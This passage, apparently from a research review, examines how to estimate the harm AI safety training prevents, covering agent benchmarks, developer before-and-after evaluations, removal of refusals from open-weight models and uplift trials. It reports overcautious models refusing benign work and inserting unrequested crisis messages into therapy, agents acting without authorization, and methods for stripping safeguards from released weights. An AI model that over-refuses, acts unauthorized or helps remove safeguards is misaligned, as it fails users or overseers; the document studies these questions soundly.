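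The large gain in helpfulness on malicious prompts doesn't mean the model helped people do harm. On the helpfulness scale, a flat refusal scores 1, an answer that offers only safety education scores 2, and one that offers useful alternatives scores 3. Training rewarded the model for explaining and redirecting, which scores at least a point more than only declining. The newer method did slightly worse on malicious requests about illegal activity, though Yuan and colleagues think the extra failures were probably minor.

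They also graded the severity of the unsafe answers, combining how bad the harm could be with how likely it was. Unsafe answers from the model trained on safe completions were less often of moderate or high severity, whatever the user's intent. On malicious prompts, the main change was fewer of the most severe answers. Yuan and colleagues separately tested the models on 620 prompts related to biological risk, including some harmless lookalikes. The two models in the controlled comparison were equally safe, and the one trained on safe completions scored about half a point higher on helpfulness. Among the released products, 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers were of moderate or high severity, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's.

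Human reviewers broadly agreed with the automatic grader. Without seeing OpenAI's policy, they compared the controlled pair's answers to 2,000 prompts about illegal activity. They rated 90% of the newer method's answers safe or borderline safe, against 87% for the older one, and the share they rated clearly unsafe was a third lower with the newer method. They found the newer method's answer more helpful 53% of the time and the older one's 30%.

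These results don't estimate K − R, because both models had safety training. But the severity results affect how researchers should estimate it. Two models can give unsafe answers equally often while one gives much less dangerous detail when it fails. In the misuse formula, that difference belongs in *a*, the share of answers good enough to be useful. A study that counts only refusals would omit this difference from its estimate of safety training's effect.

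### Training agents on safety and helpfulness

Plaut's experiments test agents and come closer to comparing models with and without safety training. They use ToolEmu, a set of 144 multi-step tasks in which one language model acts as the agent, another simulates the tools and a third scores the result. Most of the requests are legitimate but leave out something important. In one, a user asks the agent to raise a patient's dose of metformin, a diabetes drug, but doesn't specify the new dose. Safety and helpfulness get separate scores, each from 0 to 3.

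All 19 open-weight models in Plaut's study scored poorly on safety from the start, although Plaut had expected such models to start out safe and lose that safety when trained to be more helpful. The 19 included the four models that Plaut went on to train, all of which had already had safety training from their developers. The models usually acted at the first opportunity. Qwen 2.5 7B, for example, guessed a dose of metformin and entered it in the patient's records. Anything these models had learned about refusing harmful requests in chat did little to make them safer on ordinary tasks with a hidden risk, so a fall in compliance on chat tests is poor evidence about u0 − u1, the fall in harmful unauthorized actions.

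Plaut then added safety training aimed at agents. Twenty-seven models attempted every task, producing 3,888 records of their attempts. For direct preference optimization, Plaut paired better and worse attempts at the same task, making separate sets of pairs for safety, for helpfulness and for the average of the two. Plaut trained each of the four models on half the tasks and tested it on the other half. A different grader scored the final tests, to discourage the models from simply learning one grader's preferences.

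The table averages the published scores across the four models and both graders, for the training setting that allowed the models to change more.

| Additional training | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.35 | 2.22 |
| Helpfulness only | 1.48 | 2.21 |
| Safety only | 2.39 | 1.48 |
| Safety, then helpfulness | 2.24 | 1.62 |
| Helpfulness, then safety | 2.13 | 1.58 |
| Both at once | 2.13 | 1.67 |

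The models trained only on helpfulness are the best baseline here because they went through the same kind of training without the preference for safety. Safety training raised the safety score by about 0.9 points over this baseline, a large effect on a scale of 3. But the score doesn't measure how often a model acts harmfully, and the baseline models still had whatever safety training their developers had given them.

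To measure how much of the gain survived later helpfulness training, Plaut calculated

persistence = (safety after both stages − safety after helpfulness only) ÷ (safety after safety only − safety after helpfulness only)

With the averages above, this is (2.24 − 1.48) ÷ (2.39 − 1.48), or 84%. The average was also 84% at the more cautious training setting, where the four models ranged from 64% to 105%. When the order was reversed, safety training removed nearly all the effect of earlier helpfulness training, and persistence was only 11% and 4% at the two settings.

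This contrasts with earlier studies of chat models, in which further training on harmless data weakened refusals. It would benefit developers who teach safety early and abilities later. But the helpfulness training may have been too weak to undo the safety training. On its own, it did not change average helpfulness, and after safety training it recovered only about 0.14 of the 0.73 points that the models had lost. Plaut considers this explanation unlikely but doesn't rule it out, and the averages make it fairly plausible. The starting models may have had little room to become more helpful, but the safety-trained models had plenty and still improved little.

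Plaut's other main result is that, across all the trained models, gains in safety came with losses in helpfulness. A straight line accounted for 77% of the variation, and training on both goals at once only produced another point on that line. Some of the trade-off comes from the scoring. An agent that stops to ask for the missing dose typically gets 3 for safety but only 2 for helpfulness, since it hasn't finished the job, and an agent that refuses outright typically gets 3 and 0. But an agent can score 3 on both by looking up what it needs and then acting, and the training data included such attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.1, which Plaut tested but did not train, did well on both measures. So the trade-off may reflect this training method, or the smaller amount of data for the combined goal, more than any necessary conflict between safety and helpfulness.

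Safety training therefore prevents some harm by making agents do less. An estimate of the harm prevented should appear beside an estimate of the work left undone, and leaving work undone can itself be dangerous. One ToolEmu task asks the agent to send firefighters to a burning building, and Plaut points out that refusing could be among the least safe responses.

### Developers' own before-and-after figures

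Developers can test both a helpful-only model and the released one. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) argues that they should have to report both results, because either one alone can mislead. A model that refuses every dangerous request may still have dangerous abilities that a jailbreak or stolen weights would expose. Its developer should then concentrate on securing the weights and blocking jailbreaks. A model that refuses nothing may be harmless for now because it knows too little. Releasing it may then be acceptable, but the developer needs better refusals before the next model arrives.

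Bowen and colleagues found that in early 2025 few companies reported results for models both with and without safety training. OpenAI did so for its o1 model, giving scores and methods for tasks related to chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic tested a "low-refusal" version of Claude without saying how often it still refused, and did not report results for the released version. Google reported results only for the released version of Gemini 1.5. Meta described some of its tests of Llama 3.1 as "without guardrails", yet the models still refused some requests. DeepSeek published no safety evaluation of its V3 model.

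Bowen and colleagues had no access to models without safety training, so they tested released models instead. Because these models almost never refuse multiple-choice chemistry questions from a test called WMDP, the researchers used their scores on those questions as a lower bound on dangerous knowledge. They then had GPT-4o rewrite the questions as open requests, kept the 39 that a safety classifier marked unsafe, and counted how often each model answered.

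| Model | Accuracy on multiple-choice questions | Compliance with the 39 open requests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | 10–15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 10–15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 10–15% |

The models are old, and with 39 requests, a compliance rate of 10–15% means only four to six answers. The comparison between GPT-4o and o1 is still useful because they had about equal knowledge, but one answered several times as many requests as the other. They would have looked equally dangerous on a test of ability alone.

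Critics could reply that one good argument for safety is enough, so the safety-trained model's refusals don't matter if the helpful-only model can't do anything dangerous. Bowen and colleagues answer that the refusal rate still shows whether the developer's methods will be ready when a later model has dangerous capabilities. They concede that making a helpful-only model creates something worth stealing, and that their proposal addresses misuse by people, not harmful actions that a model takes on its own.

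The helpful-only figures that OpenAI published for GPT-6 Astra in 2026 measure ability. The models with and without safety training scored similarly on the coronavirus task, which suggests that the training removed little of that skill. Estimating the harm that the training prevented would also require knowing how often each model complies with the same harmful requests, which these scores don't measure.

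Even a full set of before-and-after results, as Bowen and colleagues define them, would not isolate safety training. Their "pre-mitigation" model has neither safety training nor filters, and their "post-mitigation" model may have both. Separating the two requires four measurements. Suppose, with invented numbers, that users make 100 harmful requests and that the service answers this many:

| | Filters off | Filters on |
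|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only model | 90 | 18 |
| Safety-trained model | 10 | 4 |

The before-and-after difference is 86 requests (90 − 4). Without filters, safety training accounts for 80 of them (90 − 10), the relevant figure for an open-weight model. On a hosted service with filters, it accounts for only 14 (18 − 4), because the filters would have stopped most of the rest.

Published figures cover some of these cells. Developers' ability tests of helpful-only models usually belong in the top left, and OpenAI's safety tests of its released models without system-level protections belong in the bottom left. The top right cell, a helpful-only model behind a real product's filters, matters most for an estimate for a hosted service. A developer could measure it privately without releasing anything.

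### Comparing one developer's model with another's

Outsiders who can't obtain a helpful-only model sometimes compare a cautious company's model with a more permissive company's model. Several groups did this with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that Z.ai released in June 2026. The most detailed account is *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

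GLM-5.2's behaviour depended heavily on how CAISI presented the task. It refused most of 30 cyberattack requests that stated a malicious purpose, even when CAISI used the best of 30 public jailbreaks, which tended to make its answers less detailed. But it refused none of 10 tasks from ExploitBench, the test of building attacks on V8, which had no openly malicious wording. Therefore c1, the compliance rate with safety training, was low on the first test and 100% on the second. On sensitive questions about biology, GLM-5.2 answered more often and in more detail than the American models, but less often than the other Chinese models that CAISI tested.

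CAISI's refusal tests cannot show how much of the gap between GLM-5.2 and the American models is due to safety training, because CAISI tested the models under different conditions. It ran OpenAI's and Anthropic's models with the external safeguards that the public gets, including specialised classifiers where the developer had set them up. It ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers with no safeguards added. This is a fair comparison of what an attacker would face, since a downloaded model comes without its developer's filters.

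The models also differ in ability. In a separate set of tests, GLM-5.2 captured 21.4% of the available steps in ExploitBench, against 38.1% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 40.7% for GPT-5.5. CAISI judged GLM-5.2's cyber skills about equal to those of Claude Opus 4.6, and *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security company Irregular, put it in a similar range. Irregular also found that GLM-5.2 solved none of the challenges in a suite of long attacks, although it often completed the early stages. As with Astra and its predecessor, each refusal by the more capable model withholds help that would have been more useful.

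Refusals can also prevent a tester from measuring a model's ability at all. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, relaying reporting by TechCrunch, describes the nonprofit SaferAI's tests of GLM-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. GLM-5.2 reportedly refused none of the tasks in offensive cybersecurity and dual-use biology, while Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the cyber test on it.

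That is strong evidence of a difference between the two products, but it doesn't establish how capable Opus is, which an estimate of harm prevented requires. Counting each refusal as a failure would make Opus look incapable, and leaving out the refused tasks would base its score only on tasks that looked harmless. SaferAI placed GLM-5.2 a few months behind Opus 4.7 on cyber and biological tasks, but it can't have based the cyber comparison on a complete score for Opus on this test. It is also unclear from the refusal count whether Opus itself declined or one of Anthropic's filters intervened.

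CAISI tested the abilities of the American models with their external safeguards switched off "to reduce refusals". The models still had their safety training, so refusals may still have lowered some scores. CAISI did not test helpful-only versions, which would have shown whether this happened.

Rankings of developers also depend on how a tester combines results. Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, scored 18 models on 19 public tests under varied prompts and conditions. When they used the worst case instead of the average, scores fell by 14 points for the least affected model and 37 for the most affected, so the scoring rule alone shifted the difference between those two models by 23 points. When two companies' models differ by less than that, the gap may reflect the scoring rule as much as their safety training.

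Because of these problems, a comparison between developers is a poor way to estimate K − R. It is more useful for estimating s, since someone Opus refuses may be able to get the same help from GLM-5.2.

### The costs of safety training

Safety training also causes some harm, which an estimate of net benefit has to subtract. The most familiar example is over-refusal. In the Hausa experiment by Lemofouet and colleagues, the best of the further-trained versions refused more than twice as many harmless prompts as the starting model. Because that version differs from the starting model only in the added training, this is a controlled measurement of the increase in over-refusal, though for one small model that performed very poorly in Hausa. The safe-completions experiment suggests that much of this harm is avoidable, since changing the reward made answers to benign prompts slightly more helpful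 with about the same level of safety.

Refusal rates don't count cases where the model answers but does the wrong thing out of caution. In *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful*, Suhas, Sherrill and colleagues (2026) looked for such cases in psychotherapy. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen 3.5 122B, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20B on 250 moments from synthetic sessions of prolonged exposure, a treatment for post-traumatic stress. In this treatment, the patient describes a traumatic memory in detail and stays with the distress to learn that it is bearable. Therapists avoid soothing the patient at that point because soothing reinforces avoidance of the memory.

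The models often soothed patients anyway. Three of them told the patient "you are safe" in 34% to 42% of their answers, while GPT-OSS-20B did so in only 1.6%. Qwen, Gemini and GPT-OSS repeatedly directed patients' attention away from the memory and back to the room. In 49 cases Gemini treated the memory as an emergency in progress. It told one patient who was recalling a hostage-taking to follow the instructions of the authorities at the scene. The three language models that judged the answers flagged 274 inappropriate mentions of crisis hotlines or emergency services, only two of them from Sonnet.

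Sonnet had more trouble with cognitive restructuring, an exercise from cognitive behavioural therapy in which a client learns to challenge an unhelpful thought. When Suhas and colleagues added a sentence about self-harm or similar distress to 29 ordinary exercises, Sonnet inserted a safety message in nine of them (31%), up from 0.7%. GPT-OSS-20B more often left the exercise unfinished. Qwen and Gemini were almost unaffected.

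These results show that current models can disrupt structured therapy, but they are much weaker evidence that safety training is the cause. Suhas and colleagues tested no helpful-only or base version of any model, so they could not compare models with and without safety training. A model might also learn to soothe distressed people from pre-training, since soothing is common in ordinary writing, or from general training to be pleasant. Qwen and Gemini did badly in the first therapy and well in the second, while Sonnet did the reverse. If safety training is the common cause, its effects must differ a great deal between developers. GPT-OSS-20B, the smallest open model in the group, could have left answers unfinished because it lacked the ability to complete them.

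The measurements are rough as well. No clinician judged the answers, and the three judging models agreed only weakly on whether an answer was therapeutically appropriate. The most alarming scores, for patients at imminent risk of suicide or self-harm, come from six cases. Sonnet's appropriateness score for those cases is 0.72 in one of the paper's tables and 0.33 in another.

The self-harm exercises also show why a drawback in one setting may be a benefit in another. The instructions told the models not to mention crisis services unless the client was in imminent danger, so Sonnet's safety messages broke the rules of the exercise. If a user of a general chatbot wrote the same sentence about self-harm, most people would want the assistant to check on them. The sign of H in the formula for harm to users, H = V × (h0 − h1), depends on how many vulnerable people are in each situation.

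A mental health service can train its model for that setting and add its own controls. *Beyond Simulations* (2026), an audit of 20,000 real conversations on one such service, concludes that both may contribute to safety, but it doesn't separate their effects. To test the clinical claim directly, researchers could give both therapy exercises and real pleas for help to a helpful-only and a safety-trained version of the same model, and have clinicians judge the answers.

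## Removing refusals from released models

Anyone who has a model's weights can remove most of its refusals, so outsiders who can't obtain a helpful-only model can make a substitute from an open-weight release. The safety gap is the difference in dangerous capability when the release is tested before and after this alteration. Whether the gap measures the harm that safety training prevents depends on how researchers score dangerous capability and on what else the alteration changes.

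### The gap in Llama and Qwen models

The four researchers who called for companies to report before-and-after results have also measured the gap. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) tested 11 released assistants from Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 families, ranging from 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters.

They wanted to know how often a model would give accurate, usable help in response to a dangerous request. A direct test would need dangerous questions with expert answers, and publishing such a set could itself be a hazard. They therefore measured two things separately and multiplied them:

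effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance

Accuracy is a model's score on WMDP, the researchers' earlier multiple-choice test of nearly 4,000 harmless questions related to biology, chemistry and hacking. They counted the option the model rated most probable as its answer, so refusing could not lower the score. Compliance is the share of openly dangerous questions that the model answers. A language model wrote these questions and a safety classifier removed the safe ones, leaving 1,111, including 283 about biological weapons. Another language model judged whether each reply complied.

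On the biology questions, the largest model, Llama 3.1 405B, was 85% accurate and complied with 3% of the dangerous requests, which gives 0.85 × 0.03 ≈ 0.03. After alteration it was still 85% accurate but complied with 80% of the requests, which gives 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68. The safety gap is therefore about 0.65.

The table gives the biology results for model versions that the researchers retrained to comply. The gaps are calculated from the published rates and rounded only at the end.

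| Model | Accuracy, before → after | Compliance, before → after | Product, before → after | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 57% → 57% | 2% → 58% | 0.01 → 0.33 | 0.32 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 66% → 67% | 3% → 70% | 0.02 → 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73% → 73% | 0% → 73% | 0.00 → 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82% → 82% | 18% → 78% | 0.15 → 0.64 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 85% → 85% | 3% → 80% | 0.03 → 0.68 | 0.65 |
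| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 51% → 45% | 74% → 51% | 0.38 → 0.23 | −0.15 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 67% → 67% | 75% → 79% | 0.50 → 0.53 | 0.03 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 75% → 75% | 43% → 98% | 0.32 → 0.74 | 0.41 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 81% → 82% | 20% → 95% | 0.16 → 0.78 | 0.62 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 84% → 84% | 21% → 92% | 0.18 → 0.77 | 0.60 |

Larger models were more accurate, and the alteration barely changed accuracy except in the smallest Qwen model. Dombrowski and colleagues conclude that Meta's safety training mainly suppresses answers and leaves the underlying knowledge in place. They summarise compliance as typically under 5% in the original models and up to 95% in the altered ones. The first figure holds for most of the original Llama models, but the two with 70 billion parameters complied with 18% and 39% of the biology requests, and the original Qwen models with 20% to 75%. The second figure is slightly low. The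 researchers also tried altering models by editing their weights directly, and every model of 7 billion parameters or more that they edited this way complied with at least 98%.

Their main finding is that the gap widens as models grow. The overall trend is clear, but its causes differ between the two families. Among the Llama models, the gap grew because the altered versions became more knowledgeable and more compliant. Between the 1.5-billion and 72-billion-parameter Qwen models, more than half of the increase came from the larger original model refusing more often. The gap also doesn't grow at every step. Among the directly edited Llama models, it peaked at 0.73 for the 8-billion-parameter version and fell to 0.66 for Llama 3.3 70B, whose original version was more willing to answer.

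A wide gap can therefore reflect extensive dangerous knowledge, effective refusal training, or both. Even a very dangerous model would show almost no gap if its developer had skipped safety training.

### From test scores to useful help

The gap corresponds to (c0 − c1) × a in the misuse formula, with test accuracy as a proxy for a, the share of answers good enough to be useful. On that reading, safety training made Llama 405B withhold about 65 useful answers per 100 dangerous biology questions.

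That number is probably too high, because accuracy and compliance were measured on different questions, and nobody checked whether the altered model's answers to the dangerous questions were right. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that their measure overestimates the danger if models are worse at dangerous questions than at harmless ones. Choosing among four listed answers is much easier than writing instructions that work in a laboratory. Multiplying average accuracy by average compliance also assumes, as the misuse formula does, that the two are unrelated.

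The measure also gives credit for guessing. WMDP questions have four options, so a model that knew nothing but complied with every request would get about 25% right and have an effective dangerous capability of about 0.25. Such a model may score even higher on the biology questions, since O'Brien, Casper and colleagues found in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) that always choosing the longest answer scores 46%.

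A simple correction subtracts the score a model could get with no knowledge, then rescales the result so that a perfect score is still 1. The next table shows the corrected scores for the smallest and largest Llama models.

| Score assumed to need no knowledge | Gap, Llama 1B | Gap, Llama 405B |
|---|---|---|
| None, as in the study | 0.32 | 0.65 |
| 25%, from random guessing | 0.24 | 0.62 |
| 46%, from choosing the longest answer | 0.11 | 0.56 |

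The correction in the last row may be too large, since we don't know how much the Llama models rely on answer length. Still, either correction strengthens the main finding, because the published scores exaggerate the danger of the small models. The largest model's gap is about twice the smallest model's without a correction, and nearly five times as large with the stricter one.

The researchers used no jailbreaks on the original models, so the 3% compliance rate for Llama 405B is too low a c1 for someone who keeps trying, which makes the gap too wide.

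### How altered models differ from untreated ones

An untreated model would be as good an assistant as the released one. To test whether the altered models were as good, Dombrowski and colleagues asked each version 100 trivia questions and had a Claude model rate the answers. They report that retraining typically cut quality by 10 to 30 percentage points, but their detailed results show losses of 5 to 23 points. The smallest loss was in the 405-billion-parameter Llama model, whose rating fell from 97% to 92%. This damage mostly did not show up in the multiple-choice tests. Direct editing did much less harm and lowered the Llama models' ratings by no more than 2 points.

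A retrained model is therefore a somewhat damaged substitute for an untreated one, and using it makes safety training look less valuable than it is. The directly edited models keep their quality but may make safety training look more valuable than it is, since they comply with nearly everything and an untreated model might not. The choice matters a good deal, as the gap for Llama 3.1 8B was 0.53 with the retrained version and 0.73 with the edited one. Reporting both would give readers a rough range.

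The same study shows that retraining can remove a model's refusals without anyone intending it. Retraining Llama 3.1 8B only on harmless answers, many of them refusals, raised its compliance with the biology requests from 0% to at least 74%. Companies often retrain open-weight models for their own purposes, so some people may unknowingly be using an altered model to which the original's low compliance rate no longer applies.

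### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

Dombrowski and colleagues removed refusals and tried to leave the models otherwise unchanged. OpenAI went further before it released the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained the model to be as dangerous as they could. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise, strong training infrastructure and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, but unable to build a comparable model from scratch.

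OpenAI first made a version of the model that almost never refused. It then trained one version to do as well as possible at biology, using a web browser and specialist data, and another to do as well as possible at hacking. The hacking version practised on capture-the-flag challenges, which require breaking into a system or taking apart a program to find hidden text. OpenAI did not release any of these versions.

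The study tested whether an attacker could bring the model up to the "High" level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. In biology, a model at that level gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The researchers compared the model with OpenAI's o3, which the company had judged to be below High. They used a helpful-only version of o3 for biology and the released version for hacking, where it refused only 0.7% of the time. To find out whether gpt-oss would add to what people could already download, they also compared its biological skills with those of three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

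| Biology test | Trained gpt-oss against experts | Against o3 | Against the open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long written answers about biological threats | Above (expert score 20%) | Lower | About equal to all three |
| Hard-to-find practical knowledge, multiple choice | Below (80%) | One point higher | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published laboratory protocols | Below (54%) | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
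| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | Below (36.4%) | Lower | Above all three |

The expert scores are of different kinds. For example, the 80% is the score for the experts' most common answers, which is harder to beat than a typical expert's own score. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) also puts o3 first on the multiple-choice test. It covers the final release, while the study used a nearly finished version.

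SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, ran four more tests. The trained gpt-oss did about as well as o3 on average and roughly 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser. According to OpenAI, SecureBio also found the trained gpt-oss's work less reliable and less deep than o3's.

These results show that test scores can be a poor measure of practical help. The trained model was better than the experts at writing about biological threats but worse at troubleshooting experiments, which is the kind of help a novice in a laboratory would probably need. A model that scores 85% on a multiple-choice test could easily have the same weakness.

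In hacking, the extra training made little difference. The released model had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Scores on professional-level challenges rose slightly, within the margin of error, and remained below o3's. In simulated computer networks, neither o3 nor any version of gpt-oss completed an attack without hints. Wallace and colleagues attribute most failures to general weaknesses, such as poor use of time and abandoning promising approaches too early. They estimate that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. A well-resourced attacker could make that many attempts when searching public code for flaws, but doing so on a live system would probably attract attention.

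OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the trained versions did not reach High, and the company released the model. Wallace and colleagues judged that the release might add a little to the biological capability already available.

The evaluation organisation METR (2025) reviewed the methods beforehand, within a narrow scope that OpenAI set. METR made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI says it adopted nine. METR's main remaining concern was that OpenAI had not published clear criteria for High. OpenAI said it had internal thresholds for biology and chemistry but did not share them. Outsiders can therefore see that the trained model fell short of o3, but not how close either model came to the High threshold.

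The study may understate what a real attacker could do with gpt-oss, because the researchers used fairly small training sets and simple tools. It also overstates how much gpt-oss added to existing risk, because they did not give the rival open-weight models the same dangerous training. The conclusion applies only to gpt-oss, and open-weight models have become much better at hacking since the study, as CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 shows.

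### The worst case and the untreated case

A worst-case test suits the decision whether to publish a model's weights, because the developer cannot take them back. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that evaluators should judge an open-weight model by what a well-resourced actor could train it to do. On this view, an open-weight model should count as dangerous at a lower level of capability at release than a closed one.

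Estimating the harm that safety training prevents requires a different comparison. Let R be the harm from the released model, as before, A the harm from a version that has lost only its refusals, and M the harm from a version that an attacker has also trained to be dangerous. Then

M − R = (M − A) + (A − R)

A − R approximates what safety training suppresses. M − A is what the attacker adds, which the attacker could also add to a model with no safety training. Using M as the untreated model would credit safety training with suppressing abilities that the released model did not have.

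The difference is largest where a test provokes no refusals. Removing refusals had no effect on the hacking tests, so A − R was zero and any improvement came from the extra training, M − A. The released gpt-oss scored zero on the long written questions about biological threats because it refused them all, and much of the rise there came from removing refusals. Wallace and colleagues tested the version without refusals separately in every experiment, so a reader can compare it with the released model and exclude the effect of the extra training.

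The worst-case comparison describes the most capable attacker that OpenAI considered plausible, whereas harm prevented is a total over everyone who would have used the untreated model. Very few of those people have a million dollars to spend on retraining it.

### Two readings of a large gap

If a model has a large gap and the measurement is sound, one reading is that safety training does a great deal of good, because most people use the model without modifying it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), an economic model of open-weight releases, separates opportunistic misusers from sophisticated ones. Removable safeguards can still deter the opportunists, and in this economic model they are worth including if the misuse they deter outweighs drawbacks such as hindering people who do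 defensive work.

The opposite reading is that safety training prevents little, because anyone who wants the withheld answers can get them cheaply. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites an experiment in which Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Llama 2's 70-billion-parameter chat model for under $200 of computing. Most misusers don't need to do this themselves, because thousands of altered models are already available to download. A lack of skill therefore prevents much less misuse than it would if each user had to remove the safety training.

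In the misuse formula, switching to an altered copy counts as substitution, which is part of s. The safety gap doesn't measure s, so the same 0.65 is compatible with either reading. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 people ask a model for dangerous help, 950 of them on impulse and 50 with serious intent, and that each serious user is 100 times as likely to do harm with a good answer. If each impulsive user represents one unit of expected harm, the impulsive group accounts for 950 units and the serious group for 5,000. If refusals stop every impulsive user but every serious user finds an altered copy, safety training prevents only about 16% of the expected harm even though it stops 95% of the people.

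The proportions would be different for harms that people commit on impulse, such as harassing someone with fake sexual images, where the casual group may account for most of the damage. They would also be different for a closed model, whose weights users can't alter. For rare, severe harms that take planning, the second reading seems more accurate for open-weight models, since a person prepared to spend months on an attack is unlikely to be put off by having to find another download.

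### Models that never learned the material

Removing refusals takes little effort because the knowledge is still in the model. A developer could instead keep dangerous material out of the training text, so that removing refusals would expose much less.

O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. The models had the same design and were trained on the same amount of text, but for some, the researchers first filtered out documents related to biological threats. The strictest filter removed 8 to 9% of documents. It cut scores from 43% to 35% on a version of the WMDP biology questions whose answers are harder to guess. When the models rated each answer without being shown the others, the filter cut scores from 36% to 24%, about the level of chance. Average scores on general tests hardly changed, from 56.1% to 55.5%.

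This comparison is properly controlled, but it doesn't estimate what refusals prevent, because it measures the effect of filtering and the models had no chat training. A filtered model would also have a small safety gap, since it would know little about biological threats with or without refusals. The gap therefore doesn't measure the protection that filtering provides. In the formula, filtering lowers *a* for both the treated and untreated models, leaving less harm for safety training to prevent.

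After O'Brien and colleagues trained the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats, over 10,000 steps, the models still performed worse on the biology questions than the unfiltered model. Earlier defences, added after pre-training, had usually failed within several hundred steps. The researchers acknowledge that 10,000 steps takes little compute, and think an attacker's main difficulty might be obtaining good data. Even the WMDP questions and texts, which are only a harmless proxy, cost over $200,000 to make.

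Later work has cast doubt on part of this result. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, found that the filtered model's advantage under retraining could disappear or reverse after an easy change that left each model's answers the same. Their attacks were far shorter than 10,000 steps, so the results do not rule out an advantage over a long attack. Nor do they challenge the finding that the filtered model knows less when it is released. But how quickly a model relearns material now looks like weak evidence of how thoroughly its developer kept that material out.

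Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, combined filtering with active suppression, repeatedly training the model to do worse at the unwanted subject while it learns everything else. They used medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in. At about 1 billion parameters, undoing the combination took 2.09 million tokens of medical text, compared with 0.10 million for filtering alone. This is about twenty times as much, but still only about 0.01% of the text used to train the model. They counted a defence as undone once the model could predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered one. That is a different standard from answering exam questions, so these figures are not comparable with the 300 million tokens in the earlier study.

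Deleting knowledge after a model has learned it has worked less well. *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* (Proud and Fram, 2026) tested a range of methods for removing harmless skills and facts. The methods had to remove the target, survive an attack and leave neighbouring skills intact, and no single method did all three. Reducing the relevant pre-training data may not be enough either. OpenAI roughly halved several biology-related datasets in gpt-oss's pre-training, but Wallace and colleagues compared the model with o4-mini, which had not had the same reduction, and found that gpt-oss's biological skill was about what its general ability would predict.

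Filtered models can still use dangerous material they were never trained on. When O'Brien and colleagues put a relevant scientific abstract in the prompt, the filtered models answered questions about it well. A filtered model with a search tool could therefore recover much of what its developer left out of the training data. O'Brien and colleagues add that the model probably contributes less then, since the user could have run the search and read the results without it.

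## Trials of whether AI help changes what people can do

A refusal prevents harm only if the answer would have helped someone do something they couldn't otherwise have done. Tests of a model without human users can't show how often that is true.

Researchers can test whether AI help changes what people can do by running a randomised trial. They randomly assign people to use either a model or ordinary tools, give everyone the same task, and compare the results. The model's uplift is how much better people do with it than with the tools they would otherwise use. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) uses the term for beneficial gains as well as dangerous ones. Random assignment matters because people who choose to use AI may also be more skilled or more persistent. In the misuse formula, such a trial tests together whether the answers are good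 enough to use (*a*) and whether people could have managed without them (*s*).

### The three groups an ideal trial needs

Estimating the effect of safety training requires three groups, all doing the same task. The groups closely match the three situations in Clymer and colleagues' risk model. The numbers below are invented.

| Group | Share who succeed |
|---|---|
| Ordinary tools only | 10% |
| Ordinary tools and a safety-trained model | 14% |
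| Ordinary tools and the same model without safety training | 30% |

The uplift from the safety-trained model is 4 percentage points (14 − 10). The uplift from the untreated model is 20 points (30 − 10). The effect of safety training is the difference between the two models, 16 points (30 − 14).

Most trials have only two of these groups. A trial comparing a helpful-only model with ordinary tools would measure the 20 points. Safety training could have prevented at most that much, unless the safety-trained model leaves people worse off than no model would. A trial of the released model would measure the 4 points, which could mean either that its safety training works or that the model has little relevant knowledge.

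Someone could compare the two models by subtracting one trial's uplift from the other's, if the trials used the same tasks and similar participants. With groups of equal size, the margin of error would be about 41% wider than in a direct comparison of the models, because each trial's ordinary-tools group adds its own random variation.

The result also depends on which ordinary tools participants can use. If they can use rival models, someone refused by one model can turn to another, so the result already accounts for substitution. If the researchers block all other AI, the trial will overstate what safety training prevents in a world where people can download altered models.

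### A trial with 153 novices in a laboratory

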